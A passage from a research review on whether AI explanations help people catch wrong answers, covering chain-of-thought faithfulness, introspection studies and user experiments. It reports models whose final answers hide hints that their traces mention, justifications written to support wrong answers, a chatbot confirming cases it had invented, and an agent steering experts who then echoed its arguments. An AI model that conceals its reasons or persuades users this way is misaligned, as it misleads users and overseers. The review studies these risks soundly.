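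These figures depend heavily on method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's experiment, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. Classifying Young's data a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The rate also varied with the type of hint, and models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key but only 35.5% of those stating that the model had chosen the same option before.

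For users, the gap between the trace and the final answer may matter more. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and none of its final answers. A faithful explanation would help here, because a stray tag in the question is plainly a bad reason for an answer, just as snow in the background is a bad reason to call a husky a wolf. But someone who reads only the final answer usually won't learn that the tag played a part.

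### Can a language model explain itself?

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that such failures follow from how language models work. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts more text, as it did for the answer. It doesn't look up the activations, weights or training data behind that answer, and if it has no access to them, its explanation can't reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation together may improve the answer, but it doesn't remove the problem. Sarkar calls these explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe.

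Sarkar's example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and appeared in legal databases. The lawyers treated this reply as a check, but it came from the same model that had invented the cases.

A language model has components called attention layers that carry information forward from earlier positions in the text, so later text can draw on more than the visible words. This is why the claim that the information isn't available is the weak point in the argument. Researchers have to test whether models use this information to describe themselves accurately.

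Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that models can learn to describe their own internals. They took internal features from Llama-3.1-8B and trained several models to describe what kind of input activates each one, using descriptions from existing analysis tools as the correct answers. On features not seen in training, a copy of Llama scored 76 out of 100. Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model of similar size, scored 70 after the same training, and Llama without training scored 40. Llama-3-8B, a close relative, did as well as the copy, so the advantage seems to come from similarity to the model being described. In a task closer to Young's experiment, they trained models to predict how an answer would change if part of the question, such as a hint, were missing, and again found that a model had an advantage in describing itself.

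These trained models described the original Llama, so this is self-explanation only in a loose sense. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) addresses the related worry that a model might just memorise the descriptions it sees in training. When a model's behaviour drifted during training, its descriptions matched the new behaviour more closely than they matched the fixed descriptions it was trained on. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that models trained long enough on a decision task could come to describe their acquired preferences accurately, even without training on such reports. In the models that reported faithfully, the internal pathways for making a decision and for describing it were more alike, which may eventually give researchers an independent way to check a report.

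Researchers disagree about how well models can introspect without special training. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that leading models have access to facts about their own behaviour that outsiders lack. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are more sceptical. Earlier experiments had shown that Claude models could sometimes report when researchers had tampered with their activations. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they used only the prompt to push the model towards an idea. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials too, so they may have been responding to anything unusual. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence mixed. In one study it describes, models' statements about which sentences are grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

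Sarkar's claim is too strong as a general rule, but the advice that follows from it is still sound. The best evidence that models can describe themselves accurately comes from models that researchers trained on narrow tasks, where the researchers could check the models' reports against measurements. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot why it gave an answer has no measurements to check its explanation against.

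Sarkar suggests a different use for the text. A chatbot could say that it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer. Those arguments would be a two-sided justification rather than an explanation of the model.

### A warning without a reason

A probe can flag an error that the user could never have found. Someone reading about an obscure court case may have no way to tell that the model invented a judge's name, and the model's reasons for giving that name would not help. But the probe produces only a number, which doesn't show what is wrong, so the user can't dispute the result or discover that the probe is mistaken. She has to rely on how accurate it has been on questions like hers.

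A probe could help a reader choose which steps of an argument to check. If one step in a thousand is false, a reader who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If a probe flagged 72% of false steps and 10% of true ones, she could pick her 20 from about 100 flagged steps, and her chance would rise to about 14%. This assumes that the probe works on that kind of argument. In the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano describe, the dishonest debater doesn't know which step is false. If probes mostly follow the model's own judgement, as Lu's results suggest, a probe would probably miss the false step too.

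Few experiments have given people warnings drawn from a model's internals. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to AI mistakes. The cues it lists include expressions of doubt, explanations, sources and politeness, all of which appear in the model's text. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes a dashboard that displays what a model has inferred about its user. Participants valued it for spotting biased behaviour, but this doesn't show that it helped them reject more wrong answers.

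The closest test used warnings from a model that read the text. *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 people AI answers, many with planted errors, about fictional company documents. Participants then answered questions about what the documents said, and could open them to check. They got 78.1% of the questions right with no highlighting and 84.4% when the interface highlighted suspect sentences. The score was 87.5% when the highlighting used different colours for claims that contradicted the documents and claims that the documents didn't support. Adding a short reason for each warning didn't improve the score (86.9%), though participants tended to rank the versions with more information as more useful.

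The study had too few participants to rule out that the reasons helped a little. Its warnings were also unusually accurate. GPT-5, which had access to the documents, flagged every planted error and only about 4% of the correct sentences, far better than Obeso and colleagues' probes. In a small follow-up, the researchers reversed the labels, and participants were less accurate, even though they had been told that a highlight was only a cue and that they could consult the documents.

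## Do justifications written by language models help people spot wrong answers?

Unlike a probe's warning, a chatbot's answer usually comes with plenty of reasons. In most experiments, these reasons made people accept more of the model's answers. It is less clear whether they help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and some of the boldest claims on both sides are based on weak evidence.

### Fact-checking and trivia

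In a 2024 study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Chenglei Si and colleagues asked eighty online workers to judge whether factual claims were true. Some read passages found by a search engine, while others read ChatGPT's verdict and its reasons. Those who read ChatGPT's verdict and reasons worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they tended to follow ChatGPT when it was wrong. Another group read ChatGPT's arguments both for and against each claim. This reduced over-reliance, but the group didn't do significantly better than people with the search results. Nobody saw ChatGPT's verdict without reasons, so the experiment can't show how much of the over-reliance the reasons caused.

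*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) measured how confident people were in models' answers. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then reworded the explanations to express more doubt when the model's confidence was lower. People's confidence became more realistic, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Information about the model's uncertainty helped them, and a plain percentage might also have supplied it.

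*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, which Sunnie Kim and colleagues presented at the human–computer interaction conference CHI in 2025, reports an experiment on how separate features of a model's reply affect people's reliance on its answers. The experiment involved 308 people, and the researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Supporting details made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. But people relied less on wrong answers when the reply cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The effect of contradictions is direct evidence that a visible flaw in a justification can make readers more cautious. However, a model can also support a wrong answer with a consistent explanation, which leaves readers no contradiction to notice.

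### Exam problems that few participants could solve

People can often check a factual claim against what they already know, which makes it hard to tell whether they used the justification. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) therefore chose questions that participants had the background to follow but mostly couldn't answer. The questions were mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE-Advanced, the entrance exam for India's most selective engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates recruited online.

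The answers came from DeepSeek R1, which displays its full reasoning trace. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random for each person.

The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw one more thing: R1's trace, a short summary of the trace, a one-sided justification or a two-sided justification. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the justifications. For the one-sided kind, the researchers told it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. For the two-sided kind, it wrote up to 250 words of reasons for the answer and up to 250 words against it.

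| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Two-sided justification | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

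Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided justification helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. People who read the trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer, but they accepted many more of the right ones. Their discrimination between right and wrong answers was 21.0 points, compared with 20.8 for people who read the two-sided justification, so by this measure the trace was about as informative.

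Even the one-sided justification seems to do more than persuade. Compared with showing the answer alone, it raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8.

All four kinds of text reduced "false trust", Palod and colleagues' name for the share of accepted answers that were wrong, below the level for the answer alone, although they also write that only the two-sided justification did. They suggest that false trust was highest in the answer-only group because those participants knew too little to judge a bare answer. But the other groups came from the same population, so this explanation amounts to saying that the texts helped.

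People were more willing to accept answers with the trace than with the two-sided justification. In signal detection terms, bias (c) was −0.39 with the trace and −0.19 with the two-sided justification, where a lower value means a stronger leaning towards accepting. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was practically the same, at about 0.57 with the trace and 0.54 with the two-sided justification. The two-sided group accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as the answer-only group, but more of the answers it accepted were right.

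If people kept the same acceptance rates with a model that was right 80% of the time, they would judge about 69% of its answers correctly with the trace and 65% with the two-sided justification. The two-sided justification would still be the better choice if accepting a wrong answer did more than about four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Both figures are well below the 80% people would get by accepting every answer.

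V3's objections weren't always about R1's actual answer. In the paper's worked example, R1 gave the correct value of an integral, and V3 argued against it by listing mistakes someone might make, such as getting −1 for a smaller integral whose value is 1. R1 had made none of these mistakes, but a reader who can't do the integral has no way to tell. Such objections would be informative only if V3 more often named a real mistake when there was one, and the paper doesn't report whether it did.

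### What 25 people per group can show

With 25 people judging four wrong answers each, one percentage point is about one judgement. The difference between accepting 54.2% and 46.9% of wrong answers is about seven judgements.

Palod and colleagues present their main results without significance tests, but the published rates allow a rough one. Compared with the answer alone, the trace and the two-sided justification each improved discrimination by nearly 15 points, with a standard error of about 10, so the true improvement could be anywhere from zero to more than 30 points. This estimate understates the uncertainty because it treats every judgement as independent. Each person made eight judgements, and half of the problems were the same for everyone, so a quirk in one problem could have affected a whole group.

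People who read the trace or the two-sided text did better than guessing, since 21 points is about three standard errors above zero. Readers of the trace or the one-sided justification probably accepted more right answers than the answer-only group, as those differences are about two standard errors. But the results don't rank the four kinds of text or show that any of them improved discrimination. The researchers would have needed around 90 people per group to detect a 15-point improvement reliably.

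The same caution applies to the results grouped by participants' familiarity with the problem. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. Those who claimed to know it had to give their own answer first. The table shows the share of judgements that were correct.

| Shown with the answer | "I know the answer immediately" | "I might be able to solve it" | "I cannot solve this" |
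|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| One-sided justification | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Two-sided justification | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who already knew the solution did no better with any of the texts than with the answer alone, which makes sense because they could compare R1's answer with their own. The texts seem to have helped most when people thought they might be able to solve the problem. These people may recognise a wrong step without being able to produce the right one. Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided justifications for people who are unsure. But people who couldn't solve the problem were slightly more accurate with the trace, and a slightly smaller share of the answers they accepted were wrong.

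Some of these percentages must be based on very few judgements. For example, the 79.2% could be 19 correct judgements out of 24. The drop from 80% to about 62% among people who knew the solution and read a trace or a two-sided justification would be alarming if real, but a handful of judgements could have produced it.

### Feeling helped

After each judgement, participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided justifications, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. This order is nearly the reverse of how much information the texts could contain about how R1 reached its answer. V3 wrote its justifications from the question and the answer alone, without any information about how R1 had worked. Only the trace could have influenced R1's answer.

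The paper's percentages imply these counts for the group that read the trace:

| Reader's opinion of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| It helped | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| It didn't help | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

When people felt that the trace had helped, they accepted 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. When they felt that it hadn't helped, they accepted 53% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones. Most of this group's ability to catch wrong answers therefore came from cases in which they found the trace unhelpful.

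This is roughly what we would expect if a visible flaw is stronger evidence than the absence of one. But people gave their opinion of the trace after judging the answer, so those who rejected an answer may have marked its trace down for that reason. We therefore can't tell from the counts whether flaws in the trace led people to reject answers.

### Predictions about incomes and school results

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 320 people, that varied how persuasive the model's justifications were meant to be. Half the participants judged whether someone in the US census earned more than a certain income, much as Zhang and colleagues' participants did. The other half judged whether a secondary-school student had passed a course, using 12 facts such as study time, absences and parents'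 education.

OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted the result in each case. It was right about three-quarters of the time on incomes and two-thirds on students. Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also read a paragraph that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The paragraph appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to discourage people from skipping it. Eighty people saw each version. Each person decided 20 cases and learned after every decision whether they had been right.

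Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive text would make people less accurate. They found no significant difference in accuracy between any of the versions, and chance alone would produce differences as large as these about 44% of the time. The text also didn't make people's confidence a better or worse guide to their accuracy. This result is much stronger evidence than a null result from 25 people per group, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. Luck alone makes a person's score on 20 cases vary by about 10 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a change of two or three points in a group's average.

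People who read the neutral version of the paragraph followed GPT-4o significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction. The persuasive version had a similar but less certain effect. Acceptance tapered off with the extremely persuasive version, perhaps because its language was too exaggerated to believe. Readers of that version also took longer to decide after the text had finished appearing.

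Marusich and colleagues also found that people who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With a paragraph added, acceptance of wrong predictions rose by at least as much as acceptance of right ones, so people were, if anything, worse at telling the two apart. The share of people who were more accurate than GPT-4o was about 30% among those who saw only the prediction, 31% among those who read the neutral version, and 22.5% and 24% among those who read the two persuasive versions. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, and the difference in the share of people who outperformed GPT-4o wasn't statistically significant, so both findings are tentative and need further testing.

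Justifications were unlikely to expose a wrong answer in this task. GPT-4o might predict that a student will pass because he studies five to ten hours a week, has never failed a class and wants to go to university. Those are good reasons, and the participant can already see them all on the screen. If the student fails anyway, the justification contains no mistake to find. In R1's exam problems, by contrast, any derivation of a wrong answer must contain a mistake.

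In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw GPT-4o's reasons and learned the outcome of each case did no better than those who saw only the prediction and learned the outcome. This weakens the idea that feedback helps people use explanations, which came from research on older kinds of AI. In that research, Berger, Burton and colleagues found that people seemed to benefit from explanations when they also learned the outcome of each case. Twenty cases may be too few to learn when GPT-4o's reasons are misleading, and there may have been no pattern to learn.

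### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

Experiments with paid online workers don't show what happens when people care about the decision. MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose, let researchers run an experiment during its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. The 228 screeners decided which of 48 real proposals met the standard for the next round. Seventy-two counted as experts because they were MIT Solve employees, sponsors or reviewers, and the other 156 were community volunteers.

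OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal. Screeners worked with no AI, with the recommendation alone, or with the recommendation and a written justification, which the researchers call a narrative. The researchers have interpreted the results differently in successive versions of the paper.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an early draft from 2024 by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, focuses on how often screeners followed the AI. Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without it. On criteria that call for personal judgement, screeners followed the AI's recommendation 12 points more often when it came with a narrative, but on factual criteria the narrative made no significant difference. Experts and volunteers behaved alike.

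None of this shows that people made better decisions. The draft warned that narratives could lead people to accept recommendations uncritically. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary for executives, was less careful. It described screeners with AI help as more discerning because they failed more proposals, and called the narrative version "particularly effective" because people were more likely to follow it. Readers could make the same mistake of treating acceptance as a benefit with Ye and Johnson's study of auditors from three decades earlier.

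In the 2025 version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane and colleagues also reported on the quality of the 3,002 decisions. Both groups with AI help made better decisions than the group without it. Screeners complied more when the recommendation came with a narrative, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendation alone. There were also signs that the narrative led them to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

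In the 2026 version, the supposed advantage became a disadvantage. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that recommendations alone improved the quality of decisions "whereas narrative explanations do not". The 2025 and 2026 versions describe the same number of screeners, so the change presumably comes from how the researchers analysed the decisions. That is a reason to be cautious about the claim that narratives cancelled out the AI's benefit, but both versions support the weaker claim that narratives added nothing to it.

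The harm came mostly from recommendations to reject. When GPT-4 gave reasons for failing a proposal, screeners became especially likely to fail it, including proposals that an expert panel thought should pass. They also made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly overrules the AI. The 2026 paper, as Wright quotes it, attributes this to the narrative replacing "independent verification" with persuasive text.

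Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's summary of the 2026 paper, reports that screeners without AI made the decision GPT-4 would have recommended 54% of the time, while those with AI did so about 75% of the time, with or without a narrative. If these figures are right, the recommendation alone changed nearly half of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against GPT-4, and the narrative's extra effect must have been either small overall or largely confined to rejections. Okoone also reports that screeners who read narratives let through fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected. The narratives therefore made people more likely to reject good proposals and less likely to pass bad ones, which might suit a fraud team better than a prize that is looking for unusual ideas.

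A recommendation counts as "wrong" here if the panel, which had four people according to Okoone, disagreed with it. Experts can disagree about which health projects are promising, so some of the errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. With only 48 proposals, the results may also depend on which ones GPT-4 happened to misjudge.

A newer trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested what happens when there is no right answer. It recruited 50 people experienced in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each participant analysed data with an AI agent and then recommended a policy. At each of four points in the analysis, a coin toss decided which of two defensible methods the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that method. Participants chose the favoured method 86% of the time, compared with the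 50% expected by chance.

When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% of the experts repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Their justifications sounded like their own reasoning, so a colleague would have had little reason to suspect the agent's influence. Because both options were defensible, the trial can't show whether the experts would have resisted a bad argument. No one saw the agent's preference without its arguments, so the preference alone might have been enough to influence them. The trial does show that experts can still be easily influenced when the arguments are reasonable.

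### Where the findings conflict

Across the experiments, people tend to be more willing to accept a model's answer when it comes with reasons. No experiment with an answer-only group has clearly shown that adding ordinary, one-sided reasons makes people's decisions more accurate. Two-sided justifications may help more. They reduced over-reliance in Si and colleagues' experiment, and in Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw them accepted wrong answers least often. In both cases, the advantage over other kinds of text is small enough that it could disappear in a larger study.

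Studies differ on whether justifications lead people to accept more wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that people relied more on wrong answers when the model gave supporting details, and an unplanned comparison by Marusich and colleagues suggests the same. With R1's exam problems, showing the trace did not change how often people accepted wrong answers, and showing the one-sided justification raised it only slightly. The difference between the studies could be due to chance, but it could also be real, because a reader with some schooling can test a derivation in mathematics or physics but not a list of facts about a student.

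In one of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it explained itself fluently and 37.5% when it gave only a probability of being right, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). The first version of Cohen and colleagues' paper called this a "Persuasion Paradox". In August 2026, the researchers posted a revision that dropped the phrase and reported that the differences between the four kinds of help fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). They now conclude that no single kind of help works for every task. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that the probability may still be the better warning, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

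The models in these experiments are out of date. MIT Solve's screeners used GPT-4, Marusich and colleagues collected GPT-4o's predictions in March 2025, and Palod and colleagues used DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o-mini. People's readiness to believe fluent writing has probably changed less than the models have. Marusich and colleagues also gave their prompts to more recent models and got texts similar enough that they expect similar results, but they didn't test those texts on people.

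Current models, however, would get nearly all of those entrance-exam problems right, so repeating the experiment with a current model's natural errors would require much harder problems. High-school graduates could follow at least some of R1's working, but they would be far less likely to follow justifications for problems that today's models still get wrong.

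## What decides whether people check a justification or just accept it?

People often accept reasons they could have checked. Whether they check seems to depend on what they know about the subject, how much work checking takes, what they gain by being right, and whether they form their own view before seeing the model's.

### Lay people and physicians

A reader who knows nothing about a subject has little to test a justification against. Xu, Hu and colleagues studied this effect in two experiments on skin disease, one with 623 lay people and one with 153 primary care physicians (*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026).

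The lay people looked at photographs of moles and decided whether each was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI's help, and the AI was right about ten of them. Everyone saw the AI's diagnosis and confidence. Some also saw a heat map, some saw similar photographs with the same diagnosis, and some read a paragraph by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images. A different model had made the diagnosis, so GPT-4V's paragraph was a justification, not an explanation of that model.

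The table shows how far each kind of help moved people's accuracy from what they achieved alone, in percentage points.

| Shown to lay people | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map added | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs added | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons added | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The paper writes these changes with percent signs, but they are differences in percentage points. For example, it gives a rise in average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% as 6.1%.

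There were only two possible diagnoses, so anyone who rejected a wrong one had to choose the right one. The figures therefore also show how often people accepted the AI's answers. Adding written reasons to the diagnosis made people accept right diagnoses 4.8 percentage points more often and wrong ones 6.5 points more often. This made them slightly worse at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones, even though their accuracy rose the most. Xu and colleagues found that the larger drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong was statistically significant (p = 0.035).

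Accuracy rose because the AI was usually right. Out of 1,000 such photographs, the written reasons would add about 40 correct decisions where the AI was right and remove about 11 where it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a model that was right less than about 58% of the time, the reasons would do more harm than good. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, makes a similar point in Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. She says that a wrong model hurts performance more than a right one helps, and that the team had simply trained a very good model.

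GPT-4V seldom invented anything. In one case, the AI mistook an abnormal but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the paragraph included the fact that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Doctors do look for asymmetry when they suspect melanoma, and a lay person can see whether a mole is lopsided. But she doesn't know how often harmless moles are lopsided too, so even if she checks every fact in the paragraph, she can't tell how strongly those facts support the diagnosis.

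Lay people also seemed insensitive to how good the reasons were. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people who read GPT-4V's paragraphs did about 12 points better than people who saw heat maps. Responding to poor reasons helped them in those cases, but it may also mislead them when the AI is wrong.

The physicians had a harder task, which was to type up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without its help, the physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The AI's diagnosis alone helped them most and written reasons helped least, but the gap of about 8 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The experiment therefore provides no evidence that written reasons improved physicians' accuracy,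 and only weak evidence that they reduced it.

Wrong AI diagnoses barely lowered the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own training and resisted the AI's mistakes. The result is weaker evidence for this than it sounds, because the physicians were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis follows bad advice without lowering her score.

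To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called a participant "deferential" if she answered correctly only when the AI was right. Students were deferential more often than physicians, by about 7 points. But someone with less skill will rarely solve the cases that the AI gets wrong, even if she ignores its advice, so this measure partly reflects skill. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate before they saw the AI's advice (65.8%, versus 72.5% for the others).

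Written reasons did make physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Without AI, the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. With written reasons, the correlation was 0.49, and the improvement held even when the AI was wrong. This is only part of good calibration, because a correlation doesn't show whether physicians were too confident overall. For lay people, written reasons made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

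Orson Xu, the lead author, thinks clinicians and lay people use an AI's reasons differently. He told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and compares the AI's reasons with her training, while a lay person uses them to form an initial opinion. Palod and colleagues' breakdown of results by familiarity loosely fits this, since justifications seemed to help most when people thought they might be able to solve the problem themselves.

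### What radiologists did with step-by-step reasoning

Physicians who start from a stronger position are a better test of whether experts use reasons to catch errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 American radiologists, with an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience, for *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI. The others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

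The step-by-step format helped most. Radiologists who read it were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, 7.2 points more often than those who saw the single diagnosis, and 9.7 points more often than those who saw the list. The comparison with the single diagnosis matters most here. It appears to show a clear gain in accuracy from one-sided reasons, which the experiments with lay readers did not find.

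But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases with that format, 15 with the single diagnosis, and 13 with the list, counting only its first choice. Radiologists followed right diagnoses about 90% of the time, so one extra right diagnosis out of 20 could by itself raise their accuracy by up to 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2-point advantage.

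Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. First, they used a statistical model to adjust for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the step-by-step group still did better. Second, they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong across the formats. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with the step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, and the researchers found no significant effect of the reasoning. They note that this second check excludes the cases where the advice made the most difference. With only 23 or 24 radiologists in each of these two groups, the experiment suggests a benefit but doesn't establish how large it is.

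How often radiologists followed the advice helps clarify what effect the reasoning had. The table shows the share of cases in which they gave GPT-4's diagnosis, or its first choice when it gave a list.

| Format | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
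| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors, but their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time whether they saw the reasoning or just the diagnosis. They followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the reasoning contained a mistake, slightly more often than when it was sound. Perhaps they recognised the correct diagnosis and didn't care how GPT-4 had reached it.

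The list did badly when its first choice was wrong, even though doctors are used to comparing possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options feel like a complete set, so readers stop looking for others. But each format went wrong on somewhat different cases, and the list may have failed on cases where radiologists were also drawn to the wrong diagnosis.

Specialists may gain a little from explanations in their own field. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists made decisions with an AI's prediction alone and with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on diseased cases and on healthy ones, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with the explanations. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

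### When checking is easier than solving

A reader may know enough to check a justification and still find that checking takes too long. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations help a person and an AI make better decisions together than either would alone ("complementary performance") only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer.

Fok and Weld give the example of a user deciding whether to believe an AI's claim that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, she can trust the AI blindly or solve the maze herself, and neither makes good use of the advice. If the AI draws its path, she can look along it to see whether it crosses a wall. They compare this to a class of problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check once someone supplies a solution.

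Small changes to the question can take this advantage away. If the drawn path crosses a wall, the user knows this path fails, but another may exist. If the question is which of three exits is closest, one correctly drawn path is almost no help to her, because she also needs to know how long the paths to the other two are. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help.

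Perfect checking can make even a poor model useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that has to choose among 1,000 labels for an image and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always let users tell whether it is right. Avery, who is right 80% of the time alone, accepts the AI's answer when it passes the check and otherwise works out an answer independently:

accuracy = 10% + 90% × 80% = 82%

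Blake, who is right 50% of the time alone, reaches 55% in the same way. The AI's mistakes don't lower either person's accuracy, because both catch every one. This calculation leaves out the time they spend checking, most of which would be wasted with an AI this bad.

On this view, it doesn't matter for a single decision whether the stated reasons produced the answer, as when Claude says it carried the 1.

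To support their thesis, Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of them, and all five showed complementary performance. None of the other 24 clearly did, though three seemed to, including two from Bansal and colleagues. In those three, the explanations may not have helped beyond what the answer and its confidence already provided.

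The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were known, and they had to judge whether each explanation allowed verification. They decided that written arguments did in a trivia experiment but not in one on law-school logic questions. That may well be correct, but the results could have influenced the sorting. Experiments that directly vary how hard it is to check are better evidence.

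Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five such experiments with 731 online participants. They treat accepting an AI's answer as a choice in which people weigh the effort of each option against its benefits. Accepting the answer takes no effort but sometimes leads to a mistake. Solving the task alone and checking an explanation both take effort. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only when checking it is much easier than solving the task.

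Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

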